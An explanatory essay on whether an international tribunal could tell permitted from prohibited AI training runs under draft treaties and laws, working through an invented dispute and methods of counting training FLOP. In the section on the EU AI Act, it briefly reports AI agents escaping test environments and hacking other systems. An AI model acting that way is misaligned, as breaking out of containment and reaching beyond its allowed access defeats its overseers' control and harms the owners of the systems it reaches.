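# Whether a tribunal could tell permitted from prohibited AI training runs

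## What the tribunal would have to decide

No treaty in force limits the size or purpose of AI training runs. Researchers have drafted agreements that would forbid training above a set scale or toward certain capabilities and would open data centres to foreign inspectors. If states ever sign one, a state will eventually accuse another of a training run that broke it, the other will deny the charge, and some body will have to rule. "Tribunal" here means any such body, whether a court, an arbitral panel or a council of states. The accusing state is the complainant and the accused state is the respondent.

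Governments are still a long way from such a limit. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI security risks, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, under independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He told the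 Security Council the next day that this meant agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge that the verification mechanisms available to the United States and China vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### Training, weights and FLOP

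The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. A computer converts text into numbers, combines them with numbers stored in the model by multiplying and adding, and produces a prediction, such as the next fragment of a word. The stored numbers are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

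Training makes a model's weights useful. Software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced that error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. A training run is any computing process that adjusts a model's weights in this way to improve its performance. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that the developer doesn't have to start the run over if a machine breaks.

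A training run produces a file. Its owner can copy it to another continent in an afternoon, which is impossible with a warhead or a centrifuge hall. An inspector cannot simply read from the file how much computing went into it, so a tribunal that wants to know the amount will need other evidence.

Developers usually train a model more than once. Pre-training is the first large run, on general data such as web pages and books. Post-training is any later training of the same model. It may use selected examples of good answers, or trial and error, in which software scores the model's attempts and strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. The same chips can do both training and inference. Distillation uses both, because a developer runs one model, usually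 a stronger one, to produce text (inference) and then trains another model on that text (training).

Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total arithmetic in a run, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second in the usual half-precision format. Real workloads never reach the rated speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the rated speed that they achieve is called utilisation. Multiplying the number of chips by the rated speed per chip, the utilisation and the running time in seconds gives an estimate of the run's FLOP.

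*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed proposal so far, uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for limits on capability. People worry about what the finished model could do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit that. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A state can declare the amount of computation in advance, and an inspector can at least try to check it.

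### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Their text, the MIRI draft, dates from November 2025. No government has adopted it, and Scher and his co-authors write that the political will for it does not yet exist. It is still useful because it has fifteen articles of treaty language, with definitions, numbers and institutions, that a reader can test against a set of facts.

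Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, either of which can veto its decisions. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites, and appoints the head of the technical body, whom it can also recall. The technical body tracks chips, checks declared training runs, collects information from states and whistleblowers, and proposes changes to the technical definitions. Other states may join the agreement, and the Council may invite some of them into its discussions, but they can vote only if it admits them as members.

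A complainant starts a dispute under Article XI by sending the respondent a notice of what it suspects, copied to the Council and the technical body's director. The respondent must offer a clarification within days. If that does not settle the matter, the complainant may ask the Council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying the concern", and the Council may have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a resolution. The technical body only advises, and the Council determines whether there was a violation. The article does not provide for an appeal or for referral to a court.

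Article III requires consensus for all the Council's "proactive" decisions. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding of breach presumably qualifies, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council's governance functions as working by unanimous consensus. Nothing in Article III or Article XI stops an accused member from voting on its own case, so the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves. Either can also block a finding against a third state. MIRI also suggests that the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but with only two members, that is hard to picture unless neither cares much who wins.

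Gathering evidence through a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, also requires the Council's consensus, and both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within hours to stop it, so a state on that council cannot block an inspection of its own sites with its vote alone.

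There is a serious case for the draft's arrangement. Its rationale is that no agreement on AI would work without both countries, and that each will insist on checking the other with its own intelligence services anyway. The draft therefore requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. It also concedes that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever protective action it thinks its security requires. On this view, a ruling that one of the two powers rejects would achieve little, and the draft is honest about this. But the arrangement also means that in the most dangerous case, where one of the two accuses the other, the likely result is two conflicting national intelligence assessments. A third state that brings a complaint is worse off still, because it gets only the information the Council considers appropriate.

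### Courts, arbitrators and commissions

The older arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow did not provide for rulings on compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 set up a Standing Consultative Commission, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set up a Special Verification Commission. In each, delegations from the two sides met in private to discuss compliance and work out procedures. Neither commission had a neutral member or a way to break a tie.

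Consultation worked well enough for misunderstandings and poorly for accusations. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow a radar for early warning of missile attack. The Soviet government answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The two sides argued for six years, until the Soviet foreign minister conceded in 1989 that the radar was a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, the treaty's commission met twice without result, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Consultation depends on the other side being willing to engage, and sometimes even to answer the telephone. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls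 that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

A court differs in that its judges do not take instructions from the parties and can decide by majority. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague has fifteen judges and can appoint its own experts. An arbitral panel is similar but smaller and more flexible. The parties choose the arbitrators, often three or five, and may choose people who understand data centres. They can also agree to keep the proceedings secret, which would matter a lot where the evidence includes training code and chip layouts.

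Neither kind of body can hear a case against a state that has not consented. States usually consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in one of three ways. They may agree to submit a dispute after it has arisen, join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes under it to the court, or declare in advance that they accept the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. This last form is called compulsory jurisdiction, somewhat misleadingly, since a state can decline it or withdraw from it.

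Neither the United States nor the People's Republic of China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The United States accepted it in 1946 but withdrew in 1985, after the court had decided to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for the Contra rebels. In 1972 the People's Republic rejected the previous Chinese government's 1946 declaration accepting jurisdiction, and it has never made its own. An AI agreement would therefore need a clause giving a court jurisdiction if either country were to be judged by one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the MIRI draft's dispute procedure is based, allows referral to the ICJ only by mutual consent.

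Even a clause that both states have signed would not guarantee a useful case. China accepted compulsory arbitration when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. But when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, China refused to take part and rejected the 2016 award. The arbitrators could decide the case without China's help because charts and satellite pictures show the reefs. A tribunal on AI training would find this harder, because most of the evidence it needs would be on the respondent's own computers.

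Any such case involves a burden of proof and a standard of proof. The burden of proof is the duty to establish a fact, and the side that bears it loses the point if the evidence is inconclusive. International courts ordinarily place it on the state that asserts the fact, so a complainant must prove that a prohibited run took place, and a respondent must prove, for instance, that it had permission. The standard of proof is how sure the tribunal must be before it treats a fact as established. The ICJ has never expressed this standard as a number, but it has required fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges, such as genocide.

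### An invented dispute

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force with its original numbers, and both states in the following case have consented to a tribunal's ruling.

The respondent has a declared data centre with 1,024 H100 chips, sixty-four times the size at which the draft requires a cluster to be in a monitored facility. It reported five training runs there. The first was a pre-training run of 7×10²³ FLOP. The four later runs used 8×10²² FLOP each, and the respondent filed them under different model names. It obtained separate approval for each run, which under the draft means written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. If the complainant is the United States or China, its own inspector consented to every run it now complains about.

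According to the respondent, the five runs took 29.1 days in total at 40% utilisation. These figures are at least consistent with one another. At that utilisation, 1,024 chips perform about 4.06×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the pre-training would take 20 days and each of the other four runs about 2.3 days.

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. The respondent reported a pre-training run below 10²⁴ FLOP and four later runs each below 10²³ FLOP, so all five comply as reported. The complainant says they were a single run carried out in instalments. Together they used 1.02×10²⁴ FLOP, two per cent above the limit for a training run.

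An older model generated part of the text for the pre-training run. This took a further 2×10²³ FLOP of inference, which none of the five totals includes.

The whistleblower has handed over a purported copy of the data centre's scheduler records. A scheduler is software that assigns jobs to chips and logs when each job starts and stops. The copy contains an entry for a sixth run, of 5×10²² FLOP, that the respondent never reported. On these chips, that run would have taken about a day and a half. The respondent says the copy is a forgery.

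| Computation | FLOP | Position of the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | 7×10²³ | Reported and approved |
| Four later runs | 8×10²² each | Reported and approved separately, under different model names |
| Text from the older model | 2×10²³ | Inference, outside the reported totals |
| Alleged sixth run | 5×10²² | In the whistleblower's copy; the respondent calls it forged |

The respondent also argues that the model is exempt because it is for medicine. The draft lets the technical body authorise exceptions for medical technology, among other things. The complaint reaches the tribunal two months after the last run ended, when the weights are already a finished file that may have been copied.

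The tribunal would have to answer these questions:

1. Which of the draft's limits applies to each of these runs, and does text from an older model count toward any of them?
2. How much computation did the runs really use, and can anyone measure it closely enough when the alleged excess is two per cent?
3. Were the five reported runs one run?
4. Is the copy of the scheduler records genuine, and how far can the tribunal trust the respondent's own records?
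5. Could the chips, or the building's power supply, reveal whether a sixth run took place?
6. If the evidence on the sixth run stays evenly balanced, who loses?
7. Was the model for medicine, and would that be enough to exempt it?
8. If the two sides' experts test the model and disagree about what it can do, whom should the tribunal believe?
9. What could a ruling still achieve, with the training over and the weights already in existence?

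## How drafts and laws define a forbidden run

A tribunal can apply only the text that the states signed. Drafters have defined the training they want to stop by the amount of computation it uses, by what the finished model can do, or by the methods the developer uses. A limit on computation requires a measurement of how much the run used, a ban on a capability requires a test of the model, and a list of approved methods requires someone to read the code.

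### Limits on scale

The MIRI draft limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training to 10²³ FLOP, and sets a reporting threshold at 10²² FLOP. A run above that threshold is lawful only if the state reports it beforehand, opens the training code and data to the technical body, and gets the consent of the American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train a model below the threshold without reporting it.

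Scher and colleagues favor numerical caps partly because they prevent disputes over vaguer language. Their precedents include the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But the parties can still argue about what a cap applies to, and the draft addresses this with a broad definition of a training run. It includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), learning by trial and error, and large automated searches for better training settings, if the searches update the weights.

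In a separate post explaining its 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. Scaling laws predict how a model's error in guessing the next word will fall as training computation rises. But they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and nobody can reliably convert an error rate into, say, the ability to do AI research. MIRI therefore set the limit a little below the computation used to train existing models that seemed tolerable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI concedes that it is gambling on 10²⁴ FLOP being too little for a superintelligence. One reader replied under the post that 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough, and that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit that low.

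The reasons for the two lower numbers are more practical. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist won't use that much by accident. The post-training limit addresses models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can take back the published weights, but the agreement can limit how much people improve them.

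The treaty text is broader than this reason requires. It defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training, and mentions older models only as an example. A respondent who used Scher and colleagues' notes to argue that the drafters never meant the limit to apply to new models would probably lose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a tribunal starts with the ordinary meaning of the text, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It uses drafting history mainly to confirm that meaning or to resolve an ambiguity.

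An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), would forbid states to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have them regulate systems above 10²¹. The MIRI draft applies the same 10²⁴ threshold to each run, but Miotti applies it to the computation "required to develop" a system. A natural reading of that phrase includes computation used for failed experiments and for any text that another model generated for the purpose. On a stricter reading, "required" may mean only the minimum that would have sufficed, so a wasteful developer could argue that a more efficient one would have stayed under the cap. Miotti also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit or shorter formats, so a respondent who read the definition literally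 could report almost no FLOP. Drafters could fix either problem with one sentence, but a tribunal can't add that sentence once a dispute has started.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, sets a much higher compute threshold and allows training above it. The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes; the MIRI draft has no provision on this. Developers of frontier models must publish information about the models' risks and report serious safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. New York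 and Illinois have similar frameworks.

If California miscounts a training run's compute, a company publishes a document the law doesn't require or withholds one it does. Under the MIRI draft, the same mistake means that a compliant state is found in violation of the treaty or a state that broke it is cleared.

### Definitions by capability

Both treaty drafts also define the kind of AI the drafters fear. The MIRI draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

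No court could test for this, because the only conclusive proof would be the event itself. Experts could give the model smaller tasks, but success at those would not settle the question, and failure might mean only that the testers had not brought out the model's full ability.

The draft relies little on the definition, perhaps for this reason. Article I prohibits states from activities that "materially advance toward ASI", but Scher and colleagues spell out the dangerous activities in separate articles on training, chips and research. A respondent that had complied with all of those articles would argue that it had also met the general duty. If a state exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the tribunal must assume that it intended to build superintelligence, so the complainant does not have to prove intent.

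Miotti's draft also bans human-level AI, which it defines as AI that performs at human level "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A judge could at least test whether a system meets that definition, after deciding which humans to compare it with and how wide the variety of tasks must be. Systems on sale in 2026 arguably meet it already.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti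 gives the test as exceeding human cognitive ability. A model that only matches a competent person would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under Cappelletti's.

The bill also bans "precursor" traits, so that it applies before anyone builds a superintelligence. According to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

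In the Reason article, Del Schlangen objects that AI systems already in use have these traits. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which attributes both the hacking and the automated research to today's models.

The sponsors may want that result. Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI development and to set up an agency whose duties would include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. A law with that aim would have to cover systems that have such capabilities.

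A narrower reply depends on the meaning of "process". According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic had reported by August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded with a warning that delegating tasks is different from automating the process they belong to. People still do the work between those tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to delegate. On that view, no current system automates the process of AI research.

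The ban also covers a system that "greatly" accelerates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with the research. Schlangen grants in Reason that one could debate whether a doubling is enough, and competent lawyers could argue the point for years.

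Others object to the policy itself. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. A tribunal would have to decide what "could lead to" means, rather than whether the ban is good policy. Almost any improvement in reasoning or programming could lead to superintelligence under some theory. The listed traits are easier to apply, because a court can at least have experts run a model against a test network and see whether it breaks in.

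### Approved techniques

The MIRI draft also limits runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body keeps. The draft's separate definition of the methods behind leading models suggests how much such a list might cover. That definition includes the model's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that turns measured errors into changes to the weights), the selection and generation of data, and ways of splitting the work across chips. It excludes prompting, which does not change the weights.

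The aim is to freeze the state of the art. MIRI expects monitored runs to use algorithms that existed before the agreement. A newer algorithm in the code would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

Inspectors compare the code with the list before the run starts, which seems to make this the easiest rule to judge, but the judgment depends on how finely the list describes each design. An entry for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, may not settle whether a transformer with one altered component is covered. Broad entries would let a state introduce a large improvement as part of a listed design, while narrow ones would make routine changes a breach. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body approve a set of small modifications in advance, which would allow some of those routine changes. However, the size of a change to the code is a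 poor guide to its importance, so a tribunal would need experts to tell it which changes mattered.

Narayanan has suggested a different rule, about how developers work. He thinks a closed loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in between, is a more tractable target for regulation than computation or superintelligence. Reason reports that Casar has also spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the usual name for such a loop. A judge would have to find out whether people took part in the decisions that mattered. Approvals, messages and witnesses could all be evidence of that, so the question is at least of a kind familiar to courts. It would be harder to decide if an engineer had approved every step without reading anything.

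### Does computation track danger?

Judges could probably apply a limit on the scale of a training run more confidently than a ban on a capability, but this matters little if scale is unrelated to danger.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Like Scher and colleagues, they value a measure that developers can estimate in advance and outsiders can check. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler want the threshold used only as a first filter. A model above it gets a closer look, and the findings should determine the developer's obligations.

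In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. She notes that Meta's Llama-3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than twenty times as many weights. By the usual estimates, training took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7×10²³ for Llama-3 8B. The MIRI draft would therefore have forbidden the weaker model and allowed the stronger one, subject to approval. Hooker adds that developers can make a model more capable without a larger training run, by giving it tools or more computation at inference.

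Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude measure, and Hooker does not deny that more of it usually helps if everything else stays the same. They disagree largely about whether everything else stays the same long enough to base a law on computation.

A fixed limit on computation permits more capable models as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year. Miotti proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP three years ago. At that rate, a run at the cap today achieves what took 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, which is roughly what outside analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the leading model of that year. The MIRI draft has a smaller margin. Its limit is a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a gap that one year of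 progress at the same rate would close, and a year has passed. MIRI believes that recent progress has been much faster than threefold a year.

Nobody knows the rate of efficiency progress well. Ho and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which over three years compounds to a gain of between sixfold and 150-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI-driven research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and people. Research kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest single source of uncertainty.

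These problems matter more for a fixed prohibition than for a filter. Some dangerous models will avoid closer review if a filter's threshold is outdated, but only until regulators lower it, whereas an outdated prohibition gives a state a legal defence for training them. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports the MIRI draft's reporting threshold at 10²² better than its ban at 10²⁴.

Hooker's objection has grown stronger with time, but it assumes that people keep finding better algorithms. The MIRI draft restricts that research and limits monitored runs to approved techniques. Computation would again be a fair guide to capability if those provisions held, but if they failed, a tribunal could get every number right and still approve a dangerous run.

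The technical body can also change the numbers. In an emergency, its director-general may change them immediately for thirty days, after which the Council has to agree. A state that finds it has a run above the limit must report and halt it. Article IV does not settle whether a run that was lawful when it began becomes a breach when the limit drops.

### An exemption that may decide a case

A judge may never need to apply the definition if the accused can show that an exemption applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities that create systemic risk, but Article 2 contains a broad exemption for research, testing and development on AI models before the developer places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

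In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission then asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exclusion covers such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

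The lawyers have a decent case that an internal evaluation of an unreleased model is testing before release, whatever goes wrong in it. But the Act also obliges developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble refers to appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The Commission might also argue that a test which reaches other people's computers has become a test in real-world conditions. That argument is harder to make than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and presumably nobody intended the agents to break out. The exclusion for testing before release may not help a company at all if it was already selling the model in Europe, so the launch date could matter more than anything the agents did.

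Exemptions in the MIRI draft require the technical body's permission, so a judge would first ask to see the authorisation. The exemptions can cover medical technology, safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe, and they may allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The European exclusion applies automatically to any activity that fits its description, so a court has to decide what the activity really was.

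### The definitions applied to the invented dispute

The five runs, as reported, all comply with the MIRI draft. Each of the four later runs reportedly used 8×10²² FLOP, and the limit that applies to it depends on the weights it started from. A run that started from weights produced by an earlier run was post-training, which has a limit of 10²³ FLOP, while a run that started from random weights was the pre-training of a new model, which has a much higher limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The model names in the respondent's filings don't affect which limit applies.

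The complainant would do better to argue that the four later runs were a single piece of post-training than that all five runs were one. Together, those four runs used 3.2×10²³ FLOP, more than three times what the draft allows, which would leave much less room to dispute the measurement.

The computation used to generate text with the older model counts toward neither limit, because it was inference and both limits apply to training runs. This is somewhat arbitrary, since a model also generates text during trial-and-error training, and that computation presumably counts as part of the run.

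The charge concerning the alleged sixth run is the simplest. At 5×10²² FLOP, the run would be well above the reporting threshold. If it took place, the respondent broke the agreement by not reporting it and not getting approval, even if it was unrelated to the other five.

The same facts come out differently under the other rules on scale. The table leaves the alleged sixth run aside.

| Rule | What the total includes | FLOP | Result |
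|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, runs separate | Each run by itself | 7×10²³ and four times 8×10²² | Within the limits |
| MIRI draft, all five as one run | Five runs | 1.02×10²⁴ | 2% over |
| MIRI draft, later runs as one | Four runs | 3.2×10²³ | More than three times the post-training limit |
| Miotti's draft, one system | Five runs and the generated text | 1.22×10²⁴ | 22% over |
| SB 53, one model | Five runs | 1.02×10²⁴ | About a hundredth of the threshold |

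Under Miotti's draft, the respondent could still avoid being found in violation by showing that it had built four separate systems from the same pre-trained model. Each system would then account for 9.8×10²³ FLOP, just under the cap, counting the compute for pre-training, generating the text and one later run.

A rule on capability would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. Under the precursor test in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the tribunal would have the model tested. If the model could greatly accelerate AI research, possessing it would be a breach, whatever the size of the runs and even if the respondent used it only for medicine. The complainant has no evidence that this model could destroy humanity, so the MIRI draft's definition of superintelligence would not help its case.

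The list of approved techniques doesn't help the complainant much with the five reported runs either. Inspectors from both countries checked the code and consented in writing, so the complainant would have to show that the respondent ran something other than what it had submitted. Nobody submitted code for the sixth run, so if it happened, only the respondent knows which techniques it used.

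## Measuring how much computation a run used

The MIRI draft sets every limit on scale in FLOP. Data centres have no meter for FLOP, so someone has to calculate the total, either from the model and its training data or from the chips and the time they ran. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, and stress that both only approximate the true figure. (The study shares its title and one author, Lennart Heim, with the 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler.) An approximation is good enough to tell a run of 10²³ FLOP from one of 10²⁵, but it may not be good enough to settle the invented dispute, in which the complainant alleges an excess of two per cent.

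### Counting from the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a chip multiplies each of the model's weights by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. Training then works backward through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about four more. The total for a run is therefore roughly:

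FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Suppose the respondent declared 35 billion weights and 3.33 trillion tokens for its pre-training run. The formula gives 7×10²³ FLOP, which matches the reported figure. If the four later runs trained the same model in the same way, each processed about 380 billion tokens. The alleged excess over 10²⁴ FLOP then comes from the last 95 billion of nearly 4.9 trillion tokens.

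The formula leaves out most of the computation used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06×10²⁵ from a calculation that includes such details. The gap of about six per cent is three times the excess alleged here, though they consider it small and for their purpose it is. A similar correction would raise the figure for the respondent's five runs from 1.02×10²⁴ to about 1.08×10²⁴ FLOP.

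The formula can also overestimate computation. Developers sometimes freeze most of a model's weights and train only the rest, and a frozen weight requires about four operations per token instead of six. If the respondent did this in the later runs, those runs used up to a third less computation than the formula gives.

### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

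FLOP = chips × maximum speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Each of the respondent's 1,024 chips can perform at most 990 trillion FLOP per second. Running constantly at that speed for 29.1 days, the chips would have performed a total of 2.55×10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues give the usual range of utilisation in training language models as 20 to 60 per cent.

| Utilisation | FLOP in 29.1 days | Compared with the limit of 10²⁴ |
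|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1×10²³ | About half |
| 30% | 7.6×10²³ | 24% under |
| 40% | 1.02×10²⁴ | 2% over |
| 50% | 1.27×10²⁴ | 27% over |
| 60% | 1.53×10²⁴ | 53% over |

The total passes 10²⁴ at a utilisation of 39.2 per cent. Chip time alone therefore cannot show whether the five runs exceeded the limit, even if both parties agree on the number of chips and every start and stop time. Power readings might narrow the utilisation range, but probably not to one percentage point.

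The respondent says that utilisation was 40 per cent, and a tribunal should ask how it got that figure. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP per token and dividing by the chips' maximum speed. The FLOP per token come from the model-based formula. If the respondent used this method, the chip-based calculation will always return the model-based total, so the agreement between them is not independent evidence that the total is correct.

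A tribunal could instead ask for the chips' own activity counters, but it would have to interpret them carefully. The "GPU utilisation" that ordinary monitoring software displays is the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, so a chip logged at 98 per cent could be working at a third of its maximum speed. Erben and colleagues also note that current tools cannot separate the utilisation of two jobs that share a chip.

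Erben and colleagues still recommend the chip-based method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique, and does not require a company to reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. They would use the model-based method as a cross-check. The two methods give close results when developers have disclosed enough for both, and even with some guessing the results usually differ by no more than a factor of two. That is accurate enough for a regulator that wants to find the largest models.

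### What counts as an operation

Two honest engineers can count different totals for the same run if they disagree about which operations to include. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain official counting rules for companies under the EU's AI Act. The MIRI draft has only a two-sentence definition of FLOP, which counts "mathematical operations done" either in the format the developer used or as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

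The number format matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Halving the length typically doubles the speed, so an H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the respondent trained in an 8-bit format, its chips would have passed 10²⁴ operations at a utilisation of just under 20 per cent.

Scher and colleagues do not explain how to convert between formats. Their measure of chip capacity multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, which suggests that a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones. On that reading, a run of 6×10²³ operations in 32-bit format counts as 1.2×10²⁴ and exceeds the limit. The same number of 8-bit operations still counts as 6×10²³, because the higher of the plain and converted counts applies, so a state cannot lower its total by using shorter numbers. The European Commission counts every operation once, whatever the format. Erben and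 colleagues report that extra precision improves a model only marginally at an equal number of operations, which favors the Commission's rule. In practice the two rules rarely give different results, because few developers still train mainly in 32-bit.

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, a routing step sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model and skips the rest. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, so putting the larger number into the formula would overstate the computation about eighteenfold. Erben and colleagues count only the active weights, and the MIRI draft's wording supports this, since a chip performs no operations on a weight it skips.

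The backward pass in training uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so software often discards some and recalculates them later. If it recalculates all of them, training takes about eight operations per weight per token instead of six. The Commission lets developers leave out these repeated operations. Under the MIRI draft they presumably count, because the chips performed them. A state's total would then depend partly on how much memory its chips have. It is odd for a treaty to penalise having less memory, but counting the repeats is the natural reading of "operations done".

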